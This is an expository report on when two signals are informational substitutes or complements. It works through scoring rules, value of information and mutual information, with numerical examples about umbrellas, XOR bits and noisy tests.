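# Complementary and substitutable signals: when people with private information gain by speaking first and when they gain by waiting

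## Signals, beliefs and the value of information

In decision theory and game theory, two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, describe a commuter who wonders whether it will rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds both help her, but they are substitutes, because once she has seen a dark sky, the barometer adds little. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) are complements. Either number alone is a poor guide to rain. Rain is likely when the two are close, because the air is then humid, and she needs both numbers to know whether they are close.

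Suppose the two clues are held by different people. One knows the temperature, the other knows the dew point, and an organiser pays each of them for improving a shared public forecast of rain. The person who knows the temperature can announce it at once, or she can wait until the dew point is public and then make the combined forecast herself. We need a way to measure what a clue is worth to tell which choice earns her more, and whether she would choose differently if the clues were a barometer reading and a cloudy sky. That measure starts with how a clue changes a person's beliefs.

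### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

Call the unknown outcome the event, E; here it is rain. A signal is a piece of information related to E, modelled as a random variable. A barometer that reads either "low" or "high" is a signal with two possible values. The probability that the commuter gives to rain before seeing any signal is her prior, and the probability she gives it afterwards is her posterior. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

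P(rain | low) = P(low | rain) × P(rain) / P(low).

Suppose it rains on 40 mornings out of 100, so the prior probability of rain is 40%. The barometer reads low on 30 of the 40 rainy mornings and on 10 of the 60 dry ones. That makes 40 mornings with a low reading, 30 of them rainy, so the posterior probability of rain after a low reading is 30/40, or 75%. The barometer reads high on the other 60 mornings, 10 of them rainy, so the posterior after a high reading is 10/60, or about 17%.

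The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average back to the prior: 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 16.7% = 40%. This is true of every signal, because if the commuter expected the barometer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it before looking.

Chen and Waggoner use the standard Bayesian model, in which everyone starts from the same prior, knows how the signals relate to the event, and updates without error. People in this model disagree only because they have seen different signals. These assumptions are a strong idealisation, but they isolate the effect of information.

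### What a signal is worth

Apart from satisfying curiosity, a barometer reading is valuable only for what the commuter does with it. Ronald Howard formalised this idea in 1966. A decision problem consists of the possible outcomes of E, a set of actions, and a payoff for each combination of action and outcome. The value of a signal, V(A), is the expected payoff of someone who sees A and then takes the best action given her posterior. V(none) is the expected payoff of someone who acts on the prior alone.

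The commuter's payoff is 10 if she leaves the umbrella at home and the day stays dry, 0 if she leaves it and it rains, and 5 if she carries it, whatever the weather. Under the prior, leaving it gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 and carrying it gives 5, so she leaves it and V(none) = 6. If the barometer reads "low", the chance of a dry day is only 25%, so leaving the umbrella is worth 2.5 and she carries it for a payoff of 5. If it reads "high", she leaves the umbrella and expects 10 × 5/6, or about 8.33. Hence V(A) = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8.33 = 7, and the barometer adds 1 to her expected payoff. A perfect forecast would add 2.

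A signal can never lower this value for a person who decides alone, because she can ignore it. Her best plan with a barometer reading is therefore at least as good as her best plan without one. The same holds for a second signal, so V(A,B) is never below V(A).

Another proof that a signal never lowers the expected payoff uses a function that appears throughout the theory. For each belief p about rain, let G(p) be the expected payoff of the best action at that belief. In the umbrella problem, G(p) is the larger of 5 and 10(1 − p), so its graph slopes down in a straight line until p = 50% and is flat from there on. A graph like this, which may bend upwards but never downwards, is convex. Every decision problem gives a convex G, because the expected payoff of each action is a straight line in p, and G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The value of a signal A is the average of G over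 the posteriors it leads to, V(A) = E[G(posterior)]. These posteriors average to the prior, and the average height of a convex curve at several points is never below its height at the average point (Jensen's inequality), so V(A) is at least G(prior), which is V(none).

The picture also shows why some signals have zero value. Suppose a glance at the clouds moves the commuter from 40% either to 35% or to 45%. She leaves the umbrella at home either way. Both posteriors lie on the same straight stretch of G, so the glance gains her nothing. Such a signal can still be useful in combination with another. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) gives an example with three states and three actions, one of them a safe choice that is best under the prior. The first signal partly identifies state 1, but on its own it never changes the best action, so its value is zero. The second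 signal partly identifies state 2 and adds 3/44 to the expected payoff. For someone who has already seen the first signal, the second adds 15/176, a quarter more. This is because the first signal usually points away from state 1, leaving doubt mostly between states 2 and 3, where the second signal is useful.

### Paying for an honest forecast

The commuter acts on her own belief, whereas a forecaster states hers, and whether she states it honestly depends on how she is paid. A scoring rule sets her payment according to the probability she stated and what then happened. The rule is proper if, whatever she believes, stating it honestly gives her an expected payment at least as high as any other statement would. It is strictly proper if every other statement gives her a lower expected payment.

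A simple scoring rule can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose she is paid the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, so that a 75% forecast of rain earns her 0.75 if it rains and 0.25 if it stays dry. If she believes the chance of rain is 75%, reporting 75% earns her 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 on average, while reporting 100% earns her 0.75. Meteorologists ran into a subtler case with skill scores, which rate a forecaster relative to a reference such as the local historical average. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

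The quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, repairs the fault by squaring the error. The forecaster who states q loses (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it does not. With a true belief p, her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report does not affect the second term. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so she does best only by reporting honestly. The log score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, log q for rain and log(1 − q) for a dry day. Setting the derivative of her expected score, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), to zero also gives q = p.

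The log score penalises confident errors more heavily than the quadratic score does. A forecaster who gave rain a 1% chance on a day when it rained loses about 0.98 under the quadratic score, against 0.81 if she had said 10%. Under the log score with base 2, she loses 6.6 against 3.3, and if she had said 0% her loss would be unlimited. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that the forecasting site Good Judgement Open evaluates its users by the quadratic score and its rival Metaculus by the log score. They also warn that sign conventions differ. Much of the recent literature treats scores as penalties to minimise, while Gneiting and Raftery treat them as rewards to maximise. This report treats a loss as a negative reward, because rewards suit the study of people who work for payment.

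For a proper scoring rule, G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p, and it is again convex. John McCarthy characterised proper scores by this property in 1956, and Leonard Savage developed the idea in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery proved more generally that, apart from technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex G, and strictly proper exactly when that G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches.

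For a yes-or-no event, the construction can be drawn on a graph of G against the probability of rain, from 0 to 1. When the forecaster states q, her scores come from a line that touches the curve at q. Her score if it rains is the line's height at 1, and her score if it stays dry is its height at 0. If her true belief is p, her expected score is the line's height at p. A line touching a convex curve never rises above it, so her expected score is at most the curve's height at p, which she gets by stating p. The gap between the curve and the line at p is the expected score she loses by misreporting. For the quadratic score, this gap is the (q − p)² calculated above.

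Forecasting for a score and choosing whether to carry an umbrella are mathematically the same problem. Chen and Waggoner prove this by introducing an assistant who makes the decision. The commuter states a probability of rain, the assistant takes the action that would be best if that were her true belief, and she receives the resulting payoff. She has no reason to lie, since a lie can only make the assistant choose an action suited to a different belief. This arrangement is a proper scoring rule, and every signal has the same value under it as in the original problem. In the umbrella example, a commuter who states 50% or more receives 5, and one who states less receives 10 on a dry day and nothing on a wet one.

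Dawid and Musio (2014) had already given the same construction for "virtually any decision problem" in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, and *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* contains another version. The converse is immediate because a proper scoring rule is itself a decision problem in which the action is to state a probability. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) includes a short proof.

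The umbrella rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a commuter who believes 75% loses nothing by reporting 60%. Prediction markets of the kind Chen and Waggoner analyse, by contrast, need a strictly proper rule, so that a trader making her last move has exactly one best report.

The barometer's worth in all three problems follows from the same two posteriors, 75% and 16.7%, and a different G each time.

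| Problem | G(p) | V(none) | V(A) | Gain from the barometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | larger of 5 and 10(1 − p) | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Quadratic score | −p(1 − p) | −0.240 | −0.158 | 0.082 |
| Log score, base 2 | p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) | −0.971 | −0.715 | 0.256 |

The units differ from row to row, so gains in different rows are not comparable. In the log row, G is minus the Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, and the gain is the number of bits of information the reading provides about rain, here roughly a quarter of a bit.

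### More than one person

When several people can change the same forecast, each has to consider what the others will do and what they will infer from her moves. Game theorists predict behaviour in such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by switching while the others keep to theirs. A strategy specifies what a player will announce at every turn, for every signal she might hold and every way the game might have gone so far. Players also learn from each other's moves. If the temperature holder raises the forecast, the dew-point holder considers which temperatures would have led her to do that and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best way to continue from every turn, including turns the game never reaches, given the player's beliefs and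 the others' strategies. Beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule wherever it applies, but after a move that a player's strategy never called for, the others may believe anything about that player's signal. Bayes-Nash equilibrium is weaker and requires only that each strategy be best as seen from the start of the game, so it allows equilibria that depend on empty threats. For example, the dew-point holder might plan to wreck the forecast if the temperature holder stays silent, even though this would leave him worse off. If the threat makes her speak, he never has to carry it out. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium excludes this plan because he would not want to follow it if she did stay silent.

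More information could not hurt the lone commuter, who was free to ignore it, but Chen and Waggoner note that it does not always help when there are several players. If others know that a woman has read the barometer, she may find that nobody will bet against her on the weather. Ignoring the reading would not solve this, because the others would still know she has it.

Informational complements are signals that add to each other's value. They are easy to confuse with strategic complements, which are actions. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer described strategic complements and substitutes in 1985. Actions are strategic complements when one player doing more makes the others want to do more, as when one shop's higher price lets its competitor charge more too. They are strategic substitutes when one player doing more makes the others want to do less, as often happens when firms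 choose how much to produce for the same market. Temperature and dew point are informational complements even for a commuter whose decision involves no other player, and the two shops can be in a game of strategic complements even if neither has private information.

When two people hold complementary signals, whether one speaking encourages the other to speak depends on the game's payoffs. Chen and Waggoner consider complementarity between signals and this kind of encouragement relatively unrelated, though they leave open a closer connection in some classes of games.

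## What makes two signals substitutes or complements

For someone who already has signal A, signal B adds V(A,B) − V(A) to the expected payoff. For someone who has nothing, it adds V(B) − V(none). The two signals are substitutes if having A lowers what B adds, or at least does not raise it:

V(A,B) − V(A) ≤ V(B) − V(none).

They are complements if the inequality is reversed. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, use the same inequality, but they call two signals substitutes or complements only if the relevant inequality holds in every decision problem. They also note that if the payoff is money, the left side is the most a person would pay for B when she has A, and the right side is the most she would pay when she does not.

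It makes no difference which signal comes first. Adding V(A) − V(B) to both sides turns the inequality into the same statement about what A adds. Adding V(A) − V(none) instead gives

V(A,B) − V(none) ≤ [V(A) − V(none)] + [V(B) − V(none)].

A pair of substitutes therefore adds at most the sum of what each signal adds alone, and a pair of complements adds at least that sum. The pair adds exactly that sum when, for instance, A is about tomorrow's rain, B is about an unrelated football match, and a person bets on each separately. Such signals are both substitutes and complements, unless the definition requires a strict inequality.

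A signal that is worthless by itself can only be a complement. If V(A) = V(none), then A adds zero value for someone who has no other signal, and it cannot add negative value for someone who has B. In the three-state example of Shah and colleagues, for instance, a signal that never changed the decision on its own made another signal a quarter more valuable.

Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, uses "complementary" differently, to describe sources when a person will consult only one and chooses it after she learns what decision she faces.

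### Copies and XOR

Suppose we forecast a fair coin flip, recorded as 1 or 0, and score the forecast with the quadratic rule. With no signal, the best forecast is 50%, which scores −0.25 on average. A perfect forecast scores 0, so no set of signals can raise the average score by more than 0.25.

If A and B are both exact copies of the event, whichever is revealed first adds the full 0.25, and the other adds nothing. Börgers and colleagues give the everyday example of two advisors who work from the same sources and say the same thing.

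At the other extreme, A and B are independent fair bits, and the event occurs exactly when they differ (their XOR). Someone who sees only A still gives the event a 50% chance, because B is equally likely to match A or not, while someone who sees both bits knows the answer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives a value of 0 for either signal alone and 1/4 for the two together.

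A simple cipher has the structure of XOR. Suppose an enemy sends a one-bit message that is true if a secret key is 0 and reversed if the key is 1. If the key is random, the message and the key are each worthless alone. Börgers and colleagues also describe a business case from James Dow and Gary Gorton (1993). One analyst learns whether a technology company's lead engineer is about to leave and found a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's project is likely to succeed. The company benefits if the engineer stays with a promising project or leaves with a bad one, and suffers in the other two cases. If all four combinations are equally likely, neither analyst alone has any reason to buy or sell.

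Two signals can be complements even if one of them is useful alone. Suppose a forecaster predicts the coin flip and is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a fraud, who guesses. Her prediction is right 75% of the time, so it improves the expected score from −0.25 to −0.1875. Knowing whether she is an expert is useless without the prediction. Someone who knows both is certain of the outcome half the time and no better informed than before the other half, so their expected score is −0.125.

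| Signals | A alone adds | B alone adds | Sum | Together they add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Prediction (A) and the forecaster's quality (B) | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

### More than two signals

With many signals, the natural extension is that each one adds less the more of the others a person has. Let S and T be sets of signals, with every signal in S also in T, and let i be a signal outside T. The function V is submodular if

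V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ≥ V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T)

for every such S, T and i. It is supermodular if the inequality always runs the other way. Economists use the same condition for goods, where a submodular valuation means that each extra item is worth less to a buyer who already owns more.

Neyman and Roughgarden derive a bound from submodularity. If k experts reveal their signals one after another, each signal adds at most what it would have added alone, so the separate gains sum to at least the gain from all k together. A forecaster who copies an expert chosen at random therefore gets, on average, at least 1/k of the improvement that someone with every signal would get.

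Submodularity also makes it easier to choose which signals to buy. If signals are substitutes, a buyer limited to a fixed number of them can get at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain by repeatedly choosing the signal that adds most to what she has. This method fails badly for complements. With XOR bits, for example, one bit alone adds nothing, so the buyer sees no reason to make the first purchase. Chen and Waggoner prove that for complements no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best gain unless it evaluates an exponentially large number of combinations.

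Many collections of signals are neither submodular nor supermodular. One example consists of the two XOR bits A and B and a third signal C that is a copy of A. C is worth 0 to someone with no signals, 0.25 to someone with only B, and 0 to someone with both A and B.

The Shapley value is the usual way to divide the total value of a collection of signals among them. It averages what each signal adds over all the orders in which the signals could arrive, but it does not distinguish substitutes from complements. Two copies of a signal and two XOR bits both add 0.25 in total, so by symmetry every signal in either pair gets a share of 0.125. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the Shapley value to decisions that people make with AI assistance, and reports no explicit case of complementary signals in the tasks it examined.

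### Knowing part of a signal

The definitions so far treat a signal as something a person either has or lacks. She might instead have part of it. Chen and Waggoner therefore define three versions of substitutes, which differ in what kind of partial knowledge they consider. In each version, B must add at least as much for someone who knows A′, a less informative version of A, as for someone who knows A itself:

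V(A′,B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A,B) − V(A).

- For weak substitutes, A and A′ consist of whole signals. With two signals, A′ is no signal at all and the condition is the two-signal test.
- For moderate substitutes, A′ can be any deterministic function of A. If A is a barometer reading, A′ could be the reading rounded to a whole number, or just the fact that it is below 30.
- For strong substitutes, A′ can be any garbling of A, including one with added noise. A′ could be a report of "below 30" or "above 30" that is wrong one time in ten.

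If A and B are overlapping groups of signals, A′ must include whatever they share. Complements have the same three versions with the inequality reversed. The strong version implies the moderate one, and the moderate implies the weak, because each weaker version requires the inequality to hold in fewer cases. In the strict form, the inequality must be strict whenever A′ differs from A and neither A nor B contains the other.

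Garbling A raises the value of B when the signals are copies and lowers it when they are XOR bits. Let A′ be the bit A, flipped with probability ε. If the signals are copies, someone who knows A′ gains ε(1 − ε) from learning B under the quadratic score. This gain falls from 0.25 when A′ is pure noise (ε = 1/2) to 0.09 when A′ is wrong one time in ten, and to 0 when A′ is always correct. For XOR bits the gain is 0.25 − ε(1 − ε), which rises from 0 to 0.16 to 0.25 at the same three values of ε.

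Other pairs of signals pass the weak test for substitutes but not the moderate one. Chen and Waggoner construct such a pair by combining a shared bit with an XOR. Signal A consists of bits D and X, and signal B consists of the same bit D and another bit Y. The event has two components, both fair bits. The first is D, and the second is the XOR of X and Y. A person guesses both components and gets 1.2 points if the first guess is right and 1 point if the second is.

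With no signal, she expects 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 points. With A, she knows the first component and guesses the second, so she expects 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 points. With both signals, she gets 2.2. The first signal adds 0.6 and the second adds 0.5, so A and B are weak substitutes. B adds quite a different amount for someone who knows only part of A.

| What she knows already | Her expected points | With B as well | B adds |
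|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| The shared bit D | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| The XOR bit X | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| All of A | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Once she knows D, learning the rest of A raises the value of B from 0 to 0.5, so the signals are not moderate substitutes. Once she knows X, learning the rest of A lowers the value of B from 1.1 to 0.5, so they are not moderate complements either. The weak label also depends on how many points each guess is worth. If the first guess were worth 1 point and the second 1.2, A would add 0.5 on its own and 0.6 for someone who already has B, and the same signals would be weak complements.

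The weak version is enough when signals cannot be divided, as when an engineer decides whether to install a sensor. But people who hold information can usually choose how much of it to reveal. Chen and Waggoner consider a seller who offers B to a customer who will already have A. By discarding one of B's two bits, the seller can make B either a substitute or a complement for A. The holder of A has a similar choice if she speaks first. The holder of B can then add 0.6 if she reveals nothing, 0 if she reveals D, 1.1 if she reveals X, and 0.5 if she reveals everything. The weak version compares only the first and last of these cases.

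She could also randomise, for example by exaggerating her forecast on one day in five. Under any strategy, her announcement is a function of her signal, possibly with randomness added, so anyone who knows the strategy learns a garbling of the signal. A theory of when people reveal information must allow for all these garblings, which is why Chen and Waggoner's results about markets use the strong version.

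Neyman and Roughgarden found a related problem when they studied how to combine the forecasts of k experts. They used secret sharing, a cryptographic method that divides a secret so that any r people can recover it together but any smaller group learns nothing. In their example, r is drawn at random from 1 to k and announced. With two experts, they hold copies of the secret half the time and something like XOR bits the other half. Averaged over r, each additional expert adds exactly 1/k of the total value, so the signals pass the weak test. Yet whenever r is above 1, every expert's forecast equals the prior, and nobody who sees only the forecasts can recover the secret. As a result, no method of combining the forecasts can guarantee more than 1/k of the total value, which is what copying a random expert achieves.

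Projective substitutes is a stronger condition than the weak version of substitutes. It requires that making one more signal public never makes any group of experts worse at predicting what any other group believes. Under squared error, the weak version requires this only when the second group includes the first. With the stronger condition, averaging two experts' forecasts guarantees about 71% of the possible improvement, compared with 50% for copying one at random. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) uses another stronger condition, rectangle substitutes, which requires diminishing returns to hold even after each person's signal has been narrowed to any subset of its possible values.

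### Less uncertainty, or a larger change of mind

Two other ways of writing these definitions are often easier to work with. Both start from G, the convex function that gives the best expected payoff at each belief.

The first turns G upside down. Let h = −G, and let h(E|A) be the average of h over the beliefs that A leads to. Because G is convex, information can never raise the average of h, so Chen and Waggoner treat h as a measure of uncertainty and call it a generalised entropy. What B adds is the uncertainty it removes, and signals are substitutes if

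h(E|A′) − h(E|A′,B) ≥ h(E|A) − h(E|A,B).

For the log score, h is Shannon entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin flip. With XOR signals, the entropy stays at one bit after A and drops to zero after B, while with copies it drops to zero after A. For the quadratic score, h is p(1 − p), the variance of the event.

For an everyday decision, −G need not be zero for someone who is certain, which looks odd in a measure of uncertainty. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) uses a measure that is zero under certainty: the payoff a person expects if she will learn the truth before acting, minus the payoff she expects if she acts now. The two measures differ by a linear function of p, so a signal reduces both by the same amount on average. In the umbrella problem, this second measure is 2 under the prior and averages 1 after the barometer reading, so the reading reduces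 uncertainty by 1, the same amount it adds to the expected payoff.

The second approach measures how far B moves beliefs. It uses the gap between G and a touching line, which gave the cost of misreporting a forecast and is called the Bregman divergence. For a yes-or-no event, the divergence from q to p is

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q).

For the quadratic score this is (p − q)², and for the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how much two distributions differ. What B adds for someone who has A is the average divergence between her belief before B and her belief after it:

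V(A,B) − V(A) = E[D(p_AB, p_A)],

where p_A is her belief after seeing A and p_AB her belief after seeing both.

The proof is short. By the definition of D,

D(p_AB, p_A) = G(p_AB) − G(p_A) − G′(p_A)(p_AB − p_A).

For a fixed value of A, her later belief p_AB averages to p_A over the possible values of B, just as posteriors average to the prior, so the last term averages to zero. Averaging over A as well leaves E[G(p_AB)] − E[G(p_A)], which is V(A,B) − V(A). If G has a kink at p_A, the slope of any line that touches G there works.

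The barometer moves the commuter's belief from 40% to 75% with probability 0.4 and to 16.7% with probability 0.6. The average squared movement is 0.4 × 0.35² + 0.6 × 0.233² = 0.082, which matches the gain already calculated for the quadratic score.

In this form, signals are substitutes if B moves a person's beliefs less, on average, the more she knows about A, and complements if it moves them more. This movement has to be measured by the divergence that matches the payoff. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no true distance, such as |p − q|, measures the value of news in any decision problem. They require, among other properties, that the order in which news arrives not change the total on average, and |p − q| fails this requirement. Suppose a person who believes 50% learns the truth at once. Her belief moves by 0.5. If she first gets a hint that takes her to 25% or 75%, it moves by 0.25, and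 learning the truth then moves it by another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. With squared distance, the total is 0.25 either way. They also show that each measure of uncertainty has a matching divergence. Entropy goes with Kullback-Leibler divergence and variance with squared distance, and if they are mixed, the information a person gains no longer equals the uncertainty she loses.

Shah and colleagues write the two-signal test as a difference between two average divergences, one for what A adds to someone who also has B and one for what A adds alone. At one prior in their three-state example, these are 49/64 and 44/64, so the signals are complements even though each is valuable by itself. The two signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true state is known, knowing one signal doesn't help predict the other. This property more often makes signals substitutes.

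## Why conditional independence makes signals substitutes, and where it does not

Separate noisy observations of the same fact are the standard case of conditionally independent signals. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of customers who each bought one item from the same batch. An item has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the manufacturer used good materials and a 10% chance if it used poor ones. Once someone knows which materials were used, one customer's breakage doesn't help them predict another's, but until then it does, because it makes poor materials more likely. The customers' experiences therefore partly repeat one another, which tends to make the signals substitutes.

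Their example of unconditionally independent signals is an election in which each voter knows only her own vote. The votes do not depend on each other, and together they decide the winner. Anunrojwong (2018), in *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes*, draws a similar contrast between surveyors who each estimate the amount of gold in a mine and two companies, one of which knows what a house's structure is worth and the other what its land is worth. The amount of gold influences the surveyors' estimates, whereas the values of the structure and the land make up the value of the house.

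Under the log score, either kind of independence is enough to classify a pair of signals. Under other scores it may not be.

### Entropy and mutual information

Under the log score, an honest forecaster's average loss is the Shannon entropy of the event,

H(E) = Σ P(e) log(1/P(e)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes e. With logarithms to base 2, an event with a probability of 90% has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Seeing A lowers the entropy, on average, to the conditional entropy H(E|A), and the reduction is the mutual information between A and E:

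I(A;E) = H(E) − H(E|A).

This is exactly what A adds to the expected log score.

Mutual information is symmetric. The joint entropy of A and E equals both H(A) + H(E|A) and H(E) + H(A|E), so I(A;E) also equals H(A) − H(A|E). It is never negative, and it is zero only if A and E are independent. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|E) is the mutual information between signals A and B, computed separately for each outcome of the event E and then averaged. It is zero exactly when A and B are conditionally independent given E.

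### One equation for the log score

For someone who has A, signal B adds I(B;E|A), and for someone with no signal it adds I(B;E). To compare the two amounts, consider everything B reveals about A and E together. We can count it by starting with A or by starting with E, and the total is the same:

I(A;B) + I(B;E|A) = I(B;E) + I(A;B|E).

Rearranging gives

V(A,B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(none) = I(A;B|E) − I(A;B).

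The left side is negative for substitutes and positive for complements. On the right, I(A;B) measures how much information the signals share, and I(A;B|E) measures how much they depend on each other once the event is known. Signals are substitutes if they are conditionally independent given the event, since I(A;B|E) is then zero, and complements if they are unconditionally independent, since I(A;B) is then zero. The right side is 0 − 1 for two copies of a fair bit and 1 − 0 for two XOR bits.

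Neuroscientists use the same equation and call the difference synergy. *Information-Theoretical Analysis of the Neural Code in the Rodent Temporal Lobe* applies it to an animal's direction of movement and running speed. If neurons respond to a combination of the two but to neither separately, synergy is positive. If one can infer the direction from the speed, the code is redundant and synergy is negative.

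### Two readings and two coins

Suppose the event has a 50% chance of happening and two instruments each read it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. After one reading the forecaster is 80% sure, which leaves 0.722 bits of entropy, so the first reading adds 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information. The two readings agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and she is then 94.1% sure, which leaves 0.323 bits. When they disagree, she returns to 50%, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.68 × 0.323 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.539 bits, so the second reading adds 0.722 − 0.539, or 0.182 bits (calculated from unrounded values).

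Suppose the signals are two fair coins and the event is that both land heads. The event has a probability of 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If the first coin lands tails, the event is impossible and no uncertainty remains. If it lands heads, the event depends on the second coin, and one bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the first coin provides 0.311 bits of information and the second provides the other 0.5.

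| Bits | Two readings | Two coins |
|---|---|---|
| First signal adds | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| Second signal adds | 0.182 | 0.500 |
| I(A;B\|E) | 0 | 0.189 |
| I(A;B) | 0.096 | 0 |

The lower two rows explain the difference between the upper two. Each reading provides 0.096 bits of information about the other, so the second reading is worth 0.096 bits less than the first. One coin provides no information about the other until someone learns that they did not both land heads, after which heads on one implies tails on the other. That information amounts to 0.252 bits when the event fails to happen, which is three-quarters of the time. The average is 0.189 bits, which is how much more the second coin is worth than the first. In a market that pays by the log score, the gains from the first and second signals determine who would rather trade first.

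### Signals that fit neither description

For a yes-or-no event, informative signals cannot be independent in both senses. Chen and colleagues prove this from an equation that holds for any conditionally independent signals. For particular values a and b,

P(a,b) − P(a)P(b) = P(E) P(not E) × [P(a|E) − P(a|not E)] × [P(b|E) − P(b|not E)].

If each value is informative, meaning that it is more likely under one outcome than the other, no factor on the right is zero, so the signals must be dependent. For the two instruments the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Both read "yes" 34% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. This rule need not hold for an event with more than two outcomes. If the event is the pair "tomorrow's rain and the result of a football match", a signal about the rain and a signal about the match can be independent both unconditionally and given the event.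 Under the log score, the value of having both is then the sum of their separate values.

Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of independence "mutually exclusive, but not exhaustive", because many signals have neither. Whether these signals are substitutes or complements depends on which of the two mutual informations is larger. Suppose the two instruments are still each right 80% of the time, but their errors are related. Two barometers with the same design fault might always be wrong together, while two that fail in opposite weather conditions might never be wrong together.

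| Errors occur | I(A;B\|E) | I(A;B) | First reading adds | Second reading adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 0.722 | 1 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Independently | 0 | 0.096 | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| Never together | 0.073 | 0.029 | 0.278 | 0.322 |

Two instruments that measure the same thing are complements if they are never wrong at the same time. Here they agree 60% of the time, and when they do, the forecaster can be certain that both are right. Anyone who relies on the conditional-independence result therefore has to check where the errors come from.

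### Partial knowledge and many signals

Conditional independence also gives strong substitutes under the log score. Let A′ be any garbling of A. By the symmetry of mutual information, what B adds for someone who knows A′ is

I(B;E|A′) = H(B|A′) − H(B|E,A′).

Once the event is known, A reveals nothing about B, and neither does a garbling of A. The last term is therefore just H(B|E), which leaves

I(B;E|A′) = H(B|A′) − H(B|E).

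Only H(B|A′) depends on how much of A she knows. Someone who has A learns nothing more about B from its garbling A′, so H(B|A) ≤ H(B|A′). Therefore I(B;E|A) ≤ I(B;E|A′), which is the definition of strong substitutes.

Chen and colleagues derive the same expression for what a trader earns by following someone who may have disguised her signal. Chen and Waggoner state the general theorem. Their printed proof reverses two signs, one in the expression for what B adds and one in the comparison of H(B|A′) with H(B|A), but the errors cancel, so the theorem is correct.

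With the two instruments, a forecaster gains more information from the second reading if she has only a garbled version of the first. She gains 0.182 bits if she knows the first reading exactly, 0.217 if she knows a version that is flipped with probability 0.1, and 0.278 if she knows nothing about the first.

The result extends to any number of signals. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2012) consider wireless sensors that measure the temperature in different parts of a building. They prove that if the readings are independent given the true temperatures, the information gained is submodular in the set of sensors. The 63% guarantee for choosing signals one at a time therefore applies to these sensors. A reading can be hard to predict just because the sensor is noisy, so their rule takes the uncertainty in each reading and subtracts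 H(B|E), the entropy that would remain even if the true temperatures were known.

### A strong prior under the quadratic score

The argument above relied on the symmetry of mutual information, which let us replace uncertainty about the event with uncertainty about B. Other scores lack this symmetry, and Chen and Waggoner give a counterexample for the quadratic score. An example is a machine part that is sound with probability 90% and two tests that each give the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors.

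One pass raises the probability that the part is sound to 97.3%, and one fail lowers it to 69.2%. Two passes give 99.3% and two fails give 36%. A pass and a fail cancel, returning it to 90%.

The average uncertainty p(1 − p) falls from 0.0900 to 0.0748 after one test and to 0.0558 after two. The first test adds 0.015 and the second adds 0.019, so the tests are complements. Chen and Waggoner sum the squared errors over both outcomes, "sound" and "faulty", which doubles these gains to 0.030 and 0.038. Under the log score, the first test adds 0.105 bits and the second adds 0.085, so the same tests are substitutes.

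We can see why by separating the second test's value according to the result of the first.

| Result of the first test | Probability | Second test adds, quadratic score | Second test adds, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74% | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| Fail | 26% | 0.069 | 0.239 |
| Average | | 0.019 | 0.085 |
| For comparison: no first test | | 0.015 | 0.105 |

A single fail lowers the forecaster's strong prior only to 69%, where another result can move her a long way. Under the quadratic score, a second test is worth more than four times its stand-alone value after a fail, and about a tenth of it after a pass. The gain after a fail outweighs the loss after a pass, even though passes are almost three times as common. The log score gives more weight to movements near certainty, so a second test keeps 30% of its stand-alone value after a pass and is worth only 2.3 times that value after a fail.

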